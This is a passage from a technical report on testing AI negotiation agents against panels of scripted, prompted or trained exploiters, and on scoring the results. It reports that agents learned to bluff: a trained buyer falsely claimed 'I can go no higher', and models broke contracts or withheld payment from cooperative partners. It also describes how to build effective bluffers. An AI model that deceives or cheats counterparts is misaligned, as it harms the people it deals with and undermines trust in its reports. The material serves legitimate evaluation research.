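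Too much suspicion hurt performance here too. In 97 per cent of scenarios, partners walked away from a rule-based agent that never conceded. It succeeded in only 13 per cent of scenarios, mostly those where no deal was the right outcome. With one set of protective instructions, Qwen3.5-9B committed fewer breaches, but its agreement rate fell from 59 to 26 per cent and its success rate fell by 7 percentage points.

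### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

Training can make a buyer much better at resisting pressure. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a buyer against an ordinary seller, then tested it against three hostile seller personas.

During training, the buyer and the seller both ran on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open-weight model, and bargained over Amazon products for up to six rounds. The buyer knew its own budget and the seller knew its own cost. Software prevented the seller from selling below cost. After a deal, the buyer received this reward:

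*R* = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

The buyer's reward was 1 if it paid only the seller's cost, and 0 if it paid its whole budget or made no deal. The reward was −1 if the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the format. In some negotiations the budget was below the cost, so the best result was to leave without a deal. The buyer trained on 802 products for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each. The team tested it on another 128 products, four times each.

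The team created the personas by adding a short paragraph to the seller's instructions. The begging seller pleaded sadly and desperately, the insulting seller used insults and threats, and the unyielding seller refused almost every offer while praising its own position. The table gives the average reward for the six buyers that the paper compares most closely.

| Buyer | No persona | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
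|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 or 0.23 | 0.00 or 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.09 or 0.19 | −0.02 or 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Where a cell has two figures, the first is from the paper's main table and the second is from its appendix. The trained buyer ranks first on either figure. The paper also reports the buyer's share of the surplus on completed deals, but some of these shares are incompatible with the paper's deal rates, so the reward is the safer measure.

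The trained buyer opened much lower and revealed less about its budget. In one example, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it offered $56 and said this was its maximum. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $25 and then to $30, and said it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30, giving the buyer a reward of 0.79.

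The buyer learned this in stages. At first it opened with very low offers, and between iterations 12 and 20 many negotiations ended without a deal. It then opened a little higher, and more negotiations ended in deals. Later it lowered its opening offers again but argued for them better, and still closed about 90 per cent of possible deals.

In one transcript, the buyer said "I can go no higher" when it had another $26. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found more generally that training Qwen3-8B for profit made it less honest, although the reward did not refer to deception. An agent that does well against bluffers may have learned to bluff itself, so evaluators need to check the tested agent's claims as well as its partners'.

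The personas exposed different problems. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning made a deal with the unyielding seller in about 7 per cent of negotiations, so it missed many deals but rarely lost money. Llama-3.3-70B offered more than its budget in 52 per cent of its negotiations with that seller, compared with 16 per cent when the seller had no persona. Evaluators should report missed deals and broken price limits separately, because walking away too often and overpaying need different corrections.

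Begging was much less effective than the paper's discussion suggests. Liu and colleagues attribute the frontier models' low surplus against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4 with high reasoning earned 0.38 against the begging seller and 0.40 against the seller with no persona, so begging can have reduced its surplus only slightly. The drop was slightly larger for DeepSeek and Kimi, partly because they closed fewer deals. Without the seller with no persona as a control, their low scores against the begging seller would seem to result from sympathy.

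The insulting seller did more damage, but we can't tell whether the insults caused it, because a seller told to be aggressive may also concede less. An evaluator can separate these effects by holding the seller's concessions constant and changing only its language, as SovereignNegotiation-Bench does.

### Warm, dominant and manipulative styles

The personas can combine hostility with stubbornness. A large competition gives some evidence about tone across many more strategies. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where a gain for one side was a loss for the other. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant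 and a recruiter with a job candidate, and both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents reached more deals. In the scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points and created more value for the two sides together. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal but created less joint value. Dominance had no significant effect on whether they reached a deal.

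The agent that claimed the most value tricked its counterparts into revealing their positions, but it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for how they rated the experience. The best agent overall prepared thoroughly before negotiating and guarded its strategy. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' ratings. An unpleasant style is therefore neither necessary for a good bargain nor a reliable sign of exploitation.

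These are correlations among instructions that people chose to write, and the warm instructions may have been better in other respects. All the agents ran on the same small model, which is now old. Still, the results are a reason to test the same lie in more than one tone. A friendly bluffer may keep the agent talking until it agrees, while a domineering one may get a better price but scare off cautious agents.

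### A bluffing prompt needs a capable negotiator

Telling a model to bluff doesn't make it good at bluffing. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in negotiations where one side knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own limit and a range for its partner's. The better-informed side made misleading claims but usually got the worse deal, leaving its partner with 58 to 70 per cent of the gain. In about two thirds of trials, the less-informed side opened with an offer beyond its partner's true limit, and the better-informed side conceded instead of using what it knew.

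Qwen3-8B negotiated more effectively after being trained for profit. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money on average by trading.

The choice of model can also matter more than instructions to be tough. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded 69 employees' belongings. Agents with aggressive instructions got no significantly better prices once the analysis controlled for their higher asking prices. But for the same item, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more as a seller than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. *Project Swap* (2026), a later Anthropic experiment with books, also found that the model made more difference than the instructions.

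The results for the trained buyer support the same conclusion. When GPT-5.4 without any persona replaced Qwen3-30B as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, and the high-reasoning GPT-5.4 buyer's fell from 0.40 to 0.18. Begging had lowered their rewards by only 0.07 and 0.02. A panel should therefore run its bluffers on a strong model or give them a well-designed script for their offers. Before using a bluffer, an evaluator should confirm that it earns more from a credulous reference buyer than an otherwise identical honest seller does.

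The order in which sellers reply also affects the test. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents chose among restaurants and contractors, some of which advertised invented awards, fake reviews or frightening claims about competitors. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. Yet when three sellers sent proposals, every model favoured the first to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. An agent that simply takes the first proposal never compares a doubtful claim with another seller's price. Evaluators can detect this habit by having the bluffer reply first in some runs and last in others.

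### Where hard bargaining ends

Opening with a low offer, hiding one's limit, refusing to concede and walking away are hard bargaining. These tactics may get the agent a bad price, but they don't give it false information. A partner is exploitative when its profit depends on making a false statement, breaking a promise it could have kept, or pressuring the agent into exceeding its owner's limits or revealing confidential information.

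Evaluators can measure the harm from a false statement by replaying the negotiation with the truth available to the agent. If a credulous buyer pays 95 when the seller invents a rival offer, but 80 when it knows there is no such offer, the lie cost it 15. If the seller instead asks for 95 from the start, gives no reason and refuses to lower its price, there is no lie to correct, and any loss comes from the agent's bargaining. Both results belong in the evaluation, but only the first shows that the agent is credulous.

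False claims about a partner's own limit are harder to classify. Many people accept "I can't go below 95" as ordinary haggling even from a seller who would take 60, but would object if the seller invented a rival offer or concealed a defect. Evaluators should decide before the test how to treat these claims, and count them separately from false claims about outside facts.

Conceding to an appeal isn't always a mistake. One participant in Project Deal wanted colleagues to think of them as nice and "not a haggler". In the book exchange, according to 凤凰网, some cooperative agents accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Whether an agent has conceded too much depends on what its owner asked for, so the test has to state the owner's wishes.

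### Facts that settle whether a partner bluffed

A language model can judge honesty from a transcript, but different models disagree about what counts as a lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a scale on which 0 meant an outright lie and 1 meant misleading but technically true. GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 ranked the experiments almost identically, with a correlation of 0.979, but disagreed systematically about which statements to score 0 and which to score 1. Researchers can therefore use such judges to compare agents, but not to settle whether a particular statement was a lie.

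Evaluators can avoid the problem by recording the relevant facts when they set up the negotiation:

| Tactic | What to log | What identifies it | Control partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The partner's true minimum, its actual rival offers, and the content and time of each claim | The claim contradicts the record | Makes the same claim truthfully |
| Broken promise | What the partner promised, the deadline, what it did, and whether it could have complied | The deadline passes and the partner could have complied | Keeps the same promise |
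| Emotion or authority | The partner's real situation and powers, the time of the appeal, and all offers | The agent concedes more than in a matching run without the appeal | Has a real hardship or a real rule |
| Refusing to move | Both sides' limits, all offers, and the agent's alternatives | The partner repeats its price although its limit would allow a better one | Has really reached its limit |

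In the bargaining example, the log would contain the partner's true minimum of 60, an empty list of rival offers, and the partner's claim in round two that it had a rival offer of 90. A program can compare the claim with the list and mark it as false. The log needs to include the time of each claim and offer, because a real offer in round three would not make the earlier claim true when the partner made it.

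The negotiation software should record binding offers separately from messages. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does this to compute each side's payoff without having a person or a model interpret the text. The software should also record claims and promises separately. A scripted partner can choose a claim, such as "rival offer, 90", from a list and then put it into words. A partner that writes freely can fill in a short form with each message, but someone still has to check that the form matches the message.

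It also helps to log what the agent believes. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), agents submit a message, a move and an estimate of what kind of partner they face. With such estimates, an evaluator can distinguish a buyer that believed the rival offer was real from one that doubted it and paid 95 anyway. But asking for an estimate may make the agent more suspicious, so some runs should leave it out.

Leaks and lies in free text remain hard to detect automatically. Liu searched the agents' messages for distinctive strings, such as a licence number, to detect leaks of private facts, but this method can miss paraphrases. The benchmark still relies on a language-model judge to identify the agents' own false claims, and the published results leave those claims out. Vague statements are even harder to judge. "There's been a lot of interest" might be true of a single phone call, so no log can settle whether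 it is a lie. Scripted bluffers should therefore make specific claims that the record can contradict, and evaluators should report vague ones separately.

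## Building panel members and checking that they work

An evaluator can build an exploiter by writing a rule, prompting a language model, or training a policy with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which moves earn the most reward.

| | Hand-written rule | Prompted language model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few lines of code and almost nothing to run | A page of instructions and a model call for every move | At least one training run for each exploiter |
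| Repeatability | Exact, if any random choices use a fixed seed | Varies between runs and between model versions | Steady once the weights are frozen, but a second training run may give a different policy |
| Strength | Limited to what its author thought of | Depends heavily on the model | Can find exploits that nobody listed |
| Usual failure | Can't respond to an unexpected message | Turns polite, or changes after a model update | May work only against partners like those it trained with |

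Rules suit games with few possible moves. Piche and colleagues used them in Split No-Comm, a game in which two players propose how to divide items and each can see what the items are worth to the other. Their defector always asks for all ten of every item. Their cooperator asks for all ten of an item if it values the item more than the other player does, none if it values the item less, and five if the values are equal. The defector earned 141.7 points a round against this cooperator, which earned 68.3. In Trust-and-Split, players have private information and exchange messages, so the team had to train its cooperators and defectors instead.

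### Prompted exploiters go soft

Prompting a language model is the quickest way to build an exploiter that can talk, but these models often play selfish characters poorly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model listed the inconsistencies in each portrayal and graded how serious they were. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, and selfishness is the trait an exploiter mainly needs.

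The villains often became cruder. In one scene, two cunning rulers were supposed to probe each other for weaknesses, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats. An exploiter that failed this way would look hostile in the transcript but be easy to resist.

Rewording the prompt from the third person to the first changed the average villain score by only 0.01, and turning on extended reasoning lowered it by 0.02. Scores varied far more between models, from 2.33 for Qwen3-Max to 2.96 for GLM-4.6. Yi and colleagues blame safety training. This is plausible, but they compared finished models that differ in many other ways. They also measured acting rather than profit, and newer models may play villains better.

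Developers often test service agents with simulated customers, which have a similar weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people and found the simulators so cooperative that agents succeeded more often with them than with the people. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this "benevolence bias".

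One remedy is to let a program control when the difficult behaviour happens. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers who went off topic, lost patience, sent unfinished messages or asked for impossible services. One version only described the behaviour in the prompt, while the other used separate model calls to track what the customer had said, trigger anger after delays or failures, and add digressions.

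The team tested GPT-4.1-mini on travel and restaurant bookings with customers who combined two of these behaviours. Averaged over the six combinations, its success rate was 88 per cent with the prompt-only customers and 81 per cent with the controlled ones, compared with about 93 per cent with cooperative customers of either version. Its success rate was lower with the controlled customers in five of the six combinations. None of these customers was trying to exploit the agent, but the same design would stop a partner prompted to betray from failing to do so.

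### Trained exploiters are stronger but less predictable

Training can produce much stronger exploiters than prompting. In Welfare Diplomacy, an exploiter that used a trained policy did better than prompted ones. But a reward specifies only the result, so the evaluator can't be sure what method the exploiter will learn. In Trust-and-Split, models that trained against copies of themselves told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. A model that received the same kind of reward but trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to lie about which hand won. Only the model that lied would test whether an agent believes false claims.

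A trained exploiter may also fail against unfamiliar partners. Evaluators have to measure how much it loses, because the amount varies. For example, the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained still earned more than frontier models did against a stronger seller.

### Melting Pot's procedure

Melting Pot, a suite of multiplayer games from DeepMind, combines training with hand-written rules. Its players move around a map and see it as images. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) describe how they built the background players, the partners that tested agents meet only in the final test.

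The designer first specifies what the partner should do and chooses events in the game to reward, such as eating an apple or hitting another player with a beam. In Capture the Flag, partners received 1 point for hitting an opponent, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. Because the software reports such events directly, the partner has an easier learning problem than the tested agent, which has to learn from images and the game's own rewards.

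Next, the partner trains with a varied group of players. Some of these players receive only the game's normal rewards, which makes them likely to develop the same habits as the agents the partner will later meet. Training with this group reduces the risk that the partner works only against the players it trained with.

Some behaviours are too complicated to train with a single reward. The designers instead train one network to pursue several goals, switching the goal at random moments and rewarding the network for following the current one. A short script then chooses the goals during the test. Leibo and colleagues call this a puppet. In Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting, but the harvest fails unless somebody cleans the river. The designers built a puppet that cleans only when other players are cleaning, which makes it a conditional cooperator.

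Finally, each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed players, usually some familiar and some unfamiliar. The designers reject any candidate that doesn't do what they rewarded it for.

The procedure scaled well, from more than 80 test scenarios in the first release to more than 250 in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). The 2023 contest described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used the same methods for its partners, including those in its hidden scenarios.

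Later work adapted the approach to agents that communicate in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which agents haggled, organised strikes and negotiated alliances. The organisers kept the game separate from the partners, as in Melting Pot, but based the partners on common human patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. A panel for language agents can also use the puppet design, with a script choosing each move or claim and a language model putting it into words.

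Melting Pot's final check is too weak for an exploiter panel. A partner that fails in one episode out of twenty has a 60 per cent chance of completing ten episodes without a failure, and a 21 per cent chance of completing thirty. The check also tests only whether the partner performs the chosen behaviour, and an exploiter can do that perfectly without ever profiting from anyone.

### Four acceptance tests

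Before an exploiter joins the panel, it should pass four tests.

**It profits from a known victim.** The first victim can be always cooperate, but almost any exploiter profits from it, so a second victim should have the particular weakness that the exploiter is meant to find. The betrayer, for example, starts defecting after five rounds, so a suitable victim is go-by-majority, which keeps cooperating for too long with a partner that has a good record. If an exploiter is built only to cause damage, the pass mark should be based on the victim's loss instead of the exploiter's profit.

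**A working exploiter doesn't profit from an agent known to be robust against it.** If it does, the scoring may contain an error, or the exploiter may be exploiting a weakness other than the one in its specification. The choice of robust agent depends on the exploiter, since tit-for-tat is robust against the betrayer but not against the last-round defector.

In games with free text, the evaluator may have to train the robust agent. Piche and colleagues did this with Advantage Alignment, a method that encourages an agent to help its partner when the agent's own recent results have been good and to stop helping when they have been bad. In Trust-and-Split, greedy models earned 30.0 points a round against the resulting agents, which earned 41.6 with each other, so the exploiter's gain was −11.6. The team also trained new models to exploit these agents, using eight random seeds, but they learned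 to cooperate instead.

**It follows its specification in logged play.** A program can compare a scripted exploiter's moves with its plan. For behaviour in language, Smith and colleagues had a model summarise each contestant's strategy from its code and then judge whether the logged actions matched. Evaluators can do the same with exploiters and check a sample by hand. The pipeline that planned uncooperative behaviour in the fishery rejected unsuitable plans before play began, but the model may not carry out even a good plan.

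**Its results are stable across seeds and wordings.** Advantage Alignment produced greedy agents in two of its eight runs, so an evaluator who trained only once might have chosen a defector as the robust agent. When the team used the same settings on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs failed and the model's output became malformed. Piche and colleagues found that behaviour could also depend on the format of the request for a move. The evaluator should therefore test each trained copy separately and try several equivalent versions of each prompt.

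### A betrayer that passes only on average

Suppose an evaluator prompts a language model to play the betrayer in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with messages between rounds. A perfect betrayer gains 10 points against always cooperate and against go-by-majority, but loses 6 against tit-for-tat. Against the first two strategies, its gain falls by 2 points for each late round in which it fails to defect, so a pass mark of 8 allows one such mistake per match.

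The evaluator tries four wordings of the prompt. With the first three, the model follows the plan exactly. With the fourth, it defects in round six, apologises, cooperates for three rounds and defects again in round ten.

| Test | Pass mark | Wordings 1 to 3 | Wording 4 | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain against always cooperate | At least 8 | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Gain against go-by-majority | At least 8 | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
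| Gain against tit-for-tat | 0 or less | −6 | 1 | −4.25 |
| Moves that follow the plan | At least 90% | 100% | 70% | 92.5% |

The fourth wording fails every test, even though the average across wordings passes them all. It even profits slightly from tit-for-tat, because the apology restores cooperation in time for a final defection that tit-for-tat can't punish. The marks should therefore apply to each wording separately.

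The log is also necessary. A model that defected from the first round would gain 20 points against always cooperate and lose 16 against tit-for-tat, passing both tests. But it would fail the other two tests, because it would follow only half of the plan and lose 16 points against go-by-majority.

Deleting the fourth wording wouldn't be enough to fix the betrayer, because something the tested agent writes might prompt the same apology. It is safer to have a script make the moves while the model writes the messages. The evaluator then has to repeat the tests and check that the messages don't reveal the plan.

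Real results will vary from match to match. If the gain has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 36 matches has a standard error of 0.5. An observed average of 9 would then be two standard errors above the pass mark. The 2023 Melting Pot contest used more episodes when the results mattered more, with 4 per submission in the first phase, 20 in the second and 80 in the final evaluation.

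### Setting the strength

An exploiter that defeats every agent, or none, can't help an evaluator compare them. A pilot with reference agents shows which exploiters separate good agents from bad ones. If an agent fails whenever the exploiter's gain is above zero, then of the four reference strategies from the section on defectors, only always cooperate fails against the unconditional defector. Always cooperate and go-by-majority fail against the betrayer. All except tit-for-tat fail against the random defector, and all four fail against the last-round defector.

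An agent can resist the last-round defector by defecting in round ten too. If every agent fails against an exploiter, the evaluator should find at least one reasonable strategy that passes before keeping that exploiter in the panel.

Melting Pot's designers looked for such strategies by training an agent directly on each test scenario, for up to a billion steps. They call these agents exploiters, but each one takes the tested agent's place, and its score is a rough estimate of the best possible score. The score of a player that moves at random is a rough lower limit. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random player. In five of these, all from a rock-paper-scissors game, a different learning method achieved strong results. A single learner's failure is therefore weak evidence that a test is too hard.

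The random player can also be a misleading baseline. In one cooking scenario it scored higher than every other agent because it stayed out of the way of competent partners. In a game called Coins it did so badly that all the other agents seemed to do well, although none of the tested agents had learned to cooperate. For example, if the random player scores −90, the best known agent 10 and the tested agent 0, the tested agent is nine tenths of the way up the scale. A sensible but exploitable agent would be a better choice for the bottom of the scale.

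The evaluator can adjust an exploiter by changing one setting at a time, such as the extortioner's factor, the free rider's shortfall or the round in which the betrayer turns. With a trained exploiter, the evaluator can also save copies during training. For the model that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, copies from before and after it began to profit would form a series from weak to strong. Each copy should go through the acceptance tests, because an early one may be incompetent rather than mild.

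Evaluators shouldn't weaken the panel just because every current agent fails. If the deployed agent will meet strong exploiters, that failure is an important result. By keeping weak, medium and strong versions of each exploiter, evaluators can distinguish between agents without hiding that none of them is safe.

### What to freeze and record

A panel member that runs on a language model can start behaving differently even if nobody edits its prompt. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the same GPT-4o agent and changed only the model that played its customers. The agent's success rate with customers played by Claude Sonnet 3.7 differed by nearly 9 percentage points from its rate when they were played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an evaluator switched the exploiters to a new model version between two tests, a difference of this size could look like an improvement in the tested agent.

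*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) ran one basic customer simulator on three models and scored how closely it resembled real customers. It scored 56.2 per cent on DeepSeek-V3.1, 54.3 on GPT-5.4-Mini and 41.1 on Qwen3-Next-80B, compared with 88.0 for people. A reader who knows only the simulator's name can therefore predict little about how it will behave.

For each panel member, the evaluator should freeze and record:

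- The exact model version, or the weights of a trained policy.
- The full prompt, including the required output format and any examples.
- The sampling settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and maximum length.
- The code for the game, the exploiter's script and the scoring, with a version number.
- The random seeds, and the rule for malformed answers and repeated attempts.

Shim and colleagues reran any conversation in which the simulated customer failed to pass on all the necessary information. This is reasonable, but if an exploiter fails more often with one kind of agent, discarding its failures changes the comparison between agents. Reruns are easy to overlook, so the record should include the number of discarded matches for each agent.

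The Concordia contest shows the benefit and the drawback of freezing. Every contestant's agent ran on the same open-weight model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers published the code as version 1.8.9, so others can rerun the contest years later. But the model sometimes produced meaningless output, and an exploiter running on it would now be weak.

A stronger model that runs only on a company's servers may change or disappear. If the panel uses one, the evaluator should save complete transcripts and rerun the reference agents before each round of testing. Because the reference agents stay the same, a shift in their scores means the panel has changed. The evaluator should then treat the affected exploiter as a new panel member, even if its prompt is the same, and require it to pass its acceptance tests again.

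## Combining the partners and scoring the results

An agent that always defects would pass any panel that contained only exploiters, because none of them can gain from it. The panel also needs partners that are willing to cooperate, to measure how much payoff the agent loses by always defecting.

### Control partners

The table pairs the three reference agents with two exploiters and two controls. Each cell gives the tested agent's long-run payoff per round, followed by its partner's.

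| Tested agent | Defector | Factor-2 extortioner | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0, 5 | 2.25, 3.50 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Always defect and tit-for-tat get the same results against both exploiters. But with the tit-for-tat control, always defect earns 1 while the other two agents earn 3. The always-cooperate control never retaliates, so it shows whether the tested agent exploits a defenseless partner. Always defect does, earning 5 while the control earns 0.

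Evaluators need to look at the controls' scores as well as the agent's. The always-defect agent averages 3 points with the two controls, the same as the other agents. But the controls average only 0.5 points with it, compared with 3 with the others.

Language models can show the same pattern. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tested models in supplier contracts with an exploiter that neither paid nor delivered, and with a control that kept the contract until the other side broke it. The models responded to the exploiter by breaking the contract in at least 89.5 per cent of the relevant games. But with the control, they were the first to break the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games. The 90 per cent figure is for GPT-5.6-Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods.

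As a customer facing the exploiter, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 143.3, nearly matching the 143.7 scored by a baseline agent that followed the control's policy. With the control, it cheated and scored 366.1, while the baseline scored 343.8, so ranking agents by their own payoff would have rewarded the cheating. The models had been told only to maximise their own utility. When the researchers prohibited cheating or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, the defection rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent.

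The control also needs a game in which cooperation makes sense for a self-interested agent. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. They scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The models mostly defected in games played only once, and averaged 0.072. The main exception was GPT-4o, an older model, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games and averaged −0.132, worse than if everyone had defected.

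The average rose to 0.587 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. It reached 0.695 when players could delegate their moves to a mediator, and 0.801 when they could agree on payments that depended on their actions. Showing players how new partners had behaved in the past helped much less, raising the average to 0.321 at most. A control that meets the agent only once would therefore fail most of these models, including some that cooperate when they have a reason to. Evaluators should give the control whatever the deployment offers to support cooperation, such as repeat business or enforceable contracts.

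The ranking of these mechanisms may not hold elsewhere. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that CoopEval compares particular implementations, and that mediation and contracts may have succeeded because of the voting procedure that selected each mediator or contract.

### Three scores for the same match

An evaluator could score a match against an exploiter by how far the agent's payoff exceeds its security level, which is 1 point a round here. The evaluator could instead use the margin by which the exploiter outscores the agent, or the exploiter's gain. The table compares these measures and includes the generous strategy from the section on extortioners.

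| Match | Agent's payoff above security level | Exploiter's margin | Exploiter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate against the defector | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Always cooperate against the extortioner | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Always defect against either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat against either | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Generous strategy against the extortioner | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The defector exploits Always Cooperate according to all three scores, but the scores give conflicting results for the extortioner. Always Cooperate earns 2.25 against the extortioner, well above its security level, so the first score counts yielding as a success. But the extortioner earns 3.5, which is 0.5 more than it would earn by cooperating fully, so the score based on the exploiter's gain counts the same match as exploitation.

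The margin is the least useful of the three. The extortioner outscores the generous strategy by 0.67 points a round but would have earned more by playing fair. An agent can also keep the margin down by giving up most of what it could earn. In Knight and colleagues' tournament of 204 strategies, the strategy that always defects outscored its partner in 93 per cent of matches but came 203rd by average score. The strategy with the highest average score outscored its partner in only 23 per cent of matches.

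Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, make a similar distinction. They call a strategy a rival if no co-player ever outscores it, so the margin is never positive. They use "partner" more narrowly than this report does, for a strategy that cooperates fully with its own copy and never lets a co-player earn more than the payoff from mutual cooperation, so the exploiter's gain is never positive. Always defect is only a rival, while tit-for-tat is both as long as nobody makes mistakes.

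The exploiter's gain can be misleading when players make mistakes. If each chosen move has a 5 per cent chance of being reversed, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating for each other's mistakes and average only 2.25 points. A partner that always cooperates earns 2.81 against tit-for-tat, an apparent gain of 0.56, but tit-for-tat earns even more, 3.04, so it has not been exploited. The gain appears because tit-for-tat's self-play score is a poor baseline. Evaluators should therefore count a positive gain as exploitation only if the tested agent also earns less than it does in self-play.

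Noisy matches also need a better reference agent than tit-for-tat. Murase and Baek found one, called CAPRI, which remembers three rounds. It continues mutual cooperation, accepts punishment after defecting by mistake, punishes a partner's defection once, and takes opportunities to escape mutual defection. Otherwise, it defects. When mistakes are rare, CAPRI cooperates with its copies and no partner outscores it. No deterministic strategy that remembers only one round can do both.

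### Reporting cooperation and exploitation separately

No single number can describe both how well an agent cooperates and how easily others can exploit it. A report on the three reference agents could instead look like this:

| Tested agent | Its payoff with tit-for-tat | What the always-cooperate control earns | Defector's gain | Extortioner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
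| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

The first two columns of results measure cooperation, and the last two measure exploitation, separated by archetype because the remedies differ. An agent that loses to defectors needs to notice that its partner isn't cooperating, whereas an agent that yields to extortion may be following its owner's wishes. The report should also include the agent's own payoff against each exploiter.

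### Averages and worst cases

An average summarises an archetype or a whole panel well if evaluators know roughly how common each kind of partner is and the partners don't adapt their tactics to the agent. If partners can learn which tactic works, the worst case is a better guide. Suppose nine out of ten exploiters gain nothing from an agent and the tenth gains 2 points a round. The average gain is only 0.2 points a round, but the other nine could adopt the tenth's tactic.

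An agent's average score also depends on the mix of partners. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports results from 45,600 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies. No strategy did well in every setting, and strategies tended to do best when their cooperation rate was close to the average for the field. A high average score may therefore mean only that the agent suits the panel.

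Tewolde and colleagues used another score to account for changes in the mix of models. They started with equal shares of each model, increased the shares of models that earned more, and scored every model against the final population. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second when all models had equal shares but second to last against the final population. A model that does well while others are easy to exploit may do badly once those exploitable models have disappeared.

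Taking the worst result over the entire panel gives a payoff of 0 for always cooperate and 1 for both always defect and tit-for-tat, so the controls have no influence on the comparison. It is better to find the worst result within each archetype and report the controls separately.

### Near-duplicate partners

Adding a copy of one partner can change which agent has the highest average. The next table starts with the average payoffs over the four partners above, then adds one copy at a time.

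| Panel | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four partners | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| With a second defector | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| With a second always cooperate | 2.25 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| With a second tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.80 | 2.20 |

Adding a second defector to the panel puts always-cooperate last. Adding a second always-cooperate partner instead puts always-defect first, and adding both a second defector and a second tit-for-tat partner puts tit-for-tat first. Real panels rarely contain exact copies, but five wordings of the same betrayer's prompt can have almost the same effect.

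*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which adjusts for duplicates automatically. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent to maximise the score and the other picks a task to minimise it. The tasks' weights come from an equilibrium of this game. If two tasks are identical, they share the weight that one of them would have had. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a rating that also adjusts for duplicates, for games where one player's gain isn't necessarily another's loss. CoopEval uses this rating alongside the average payoff.

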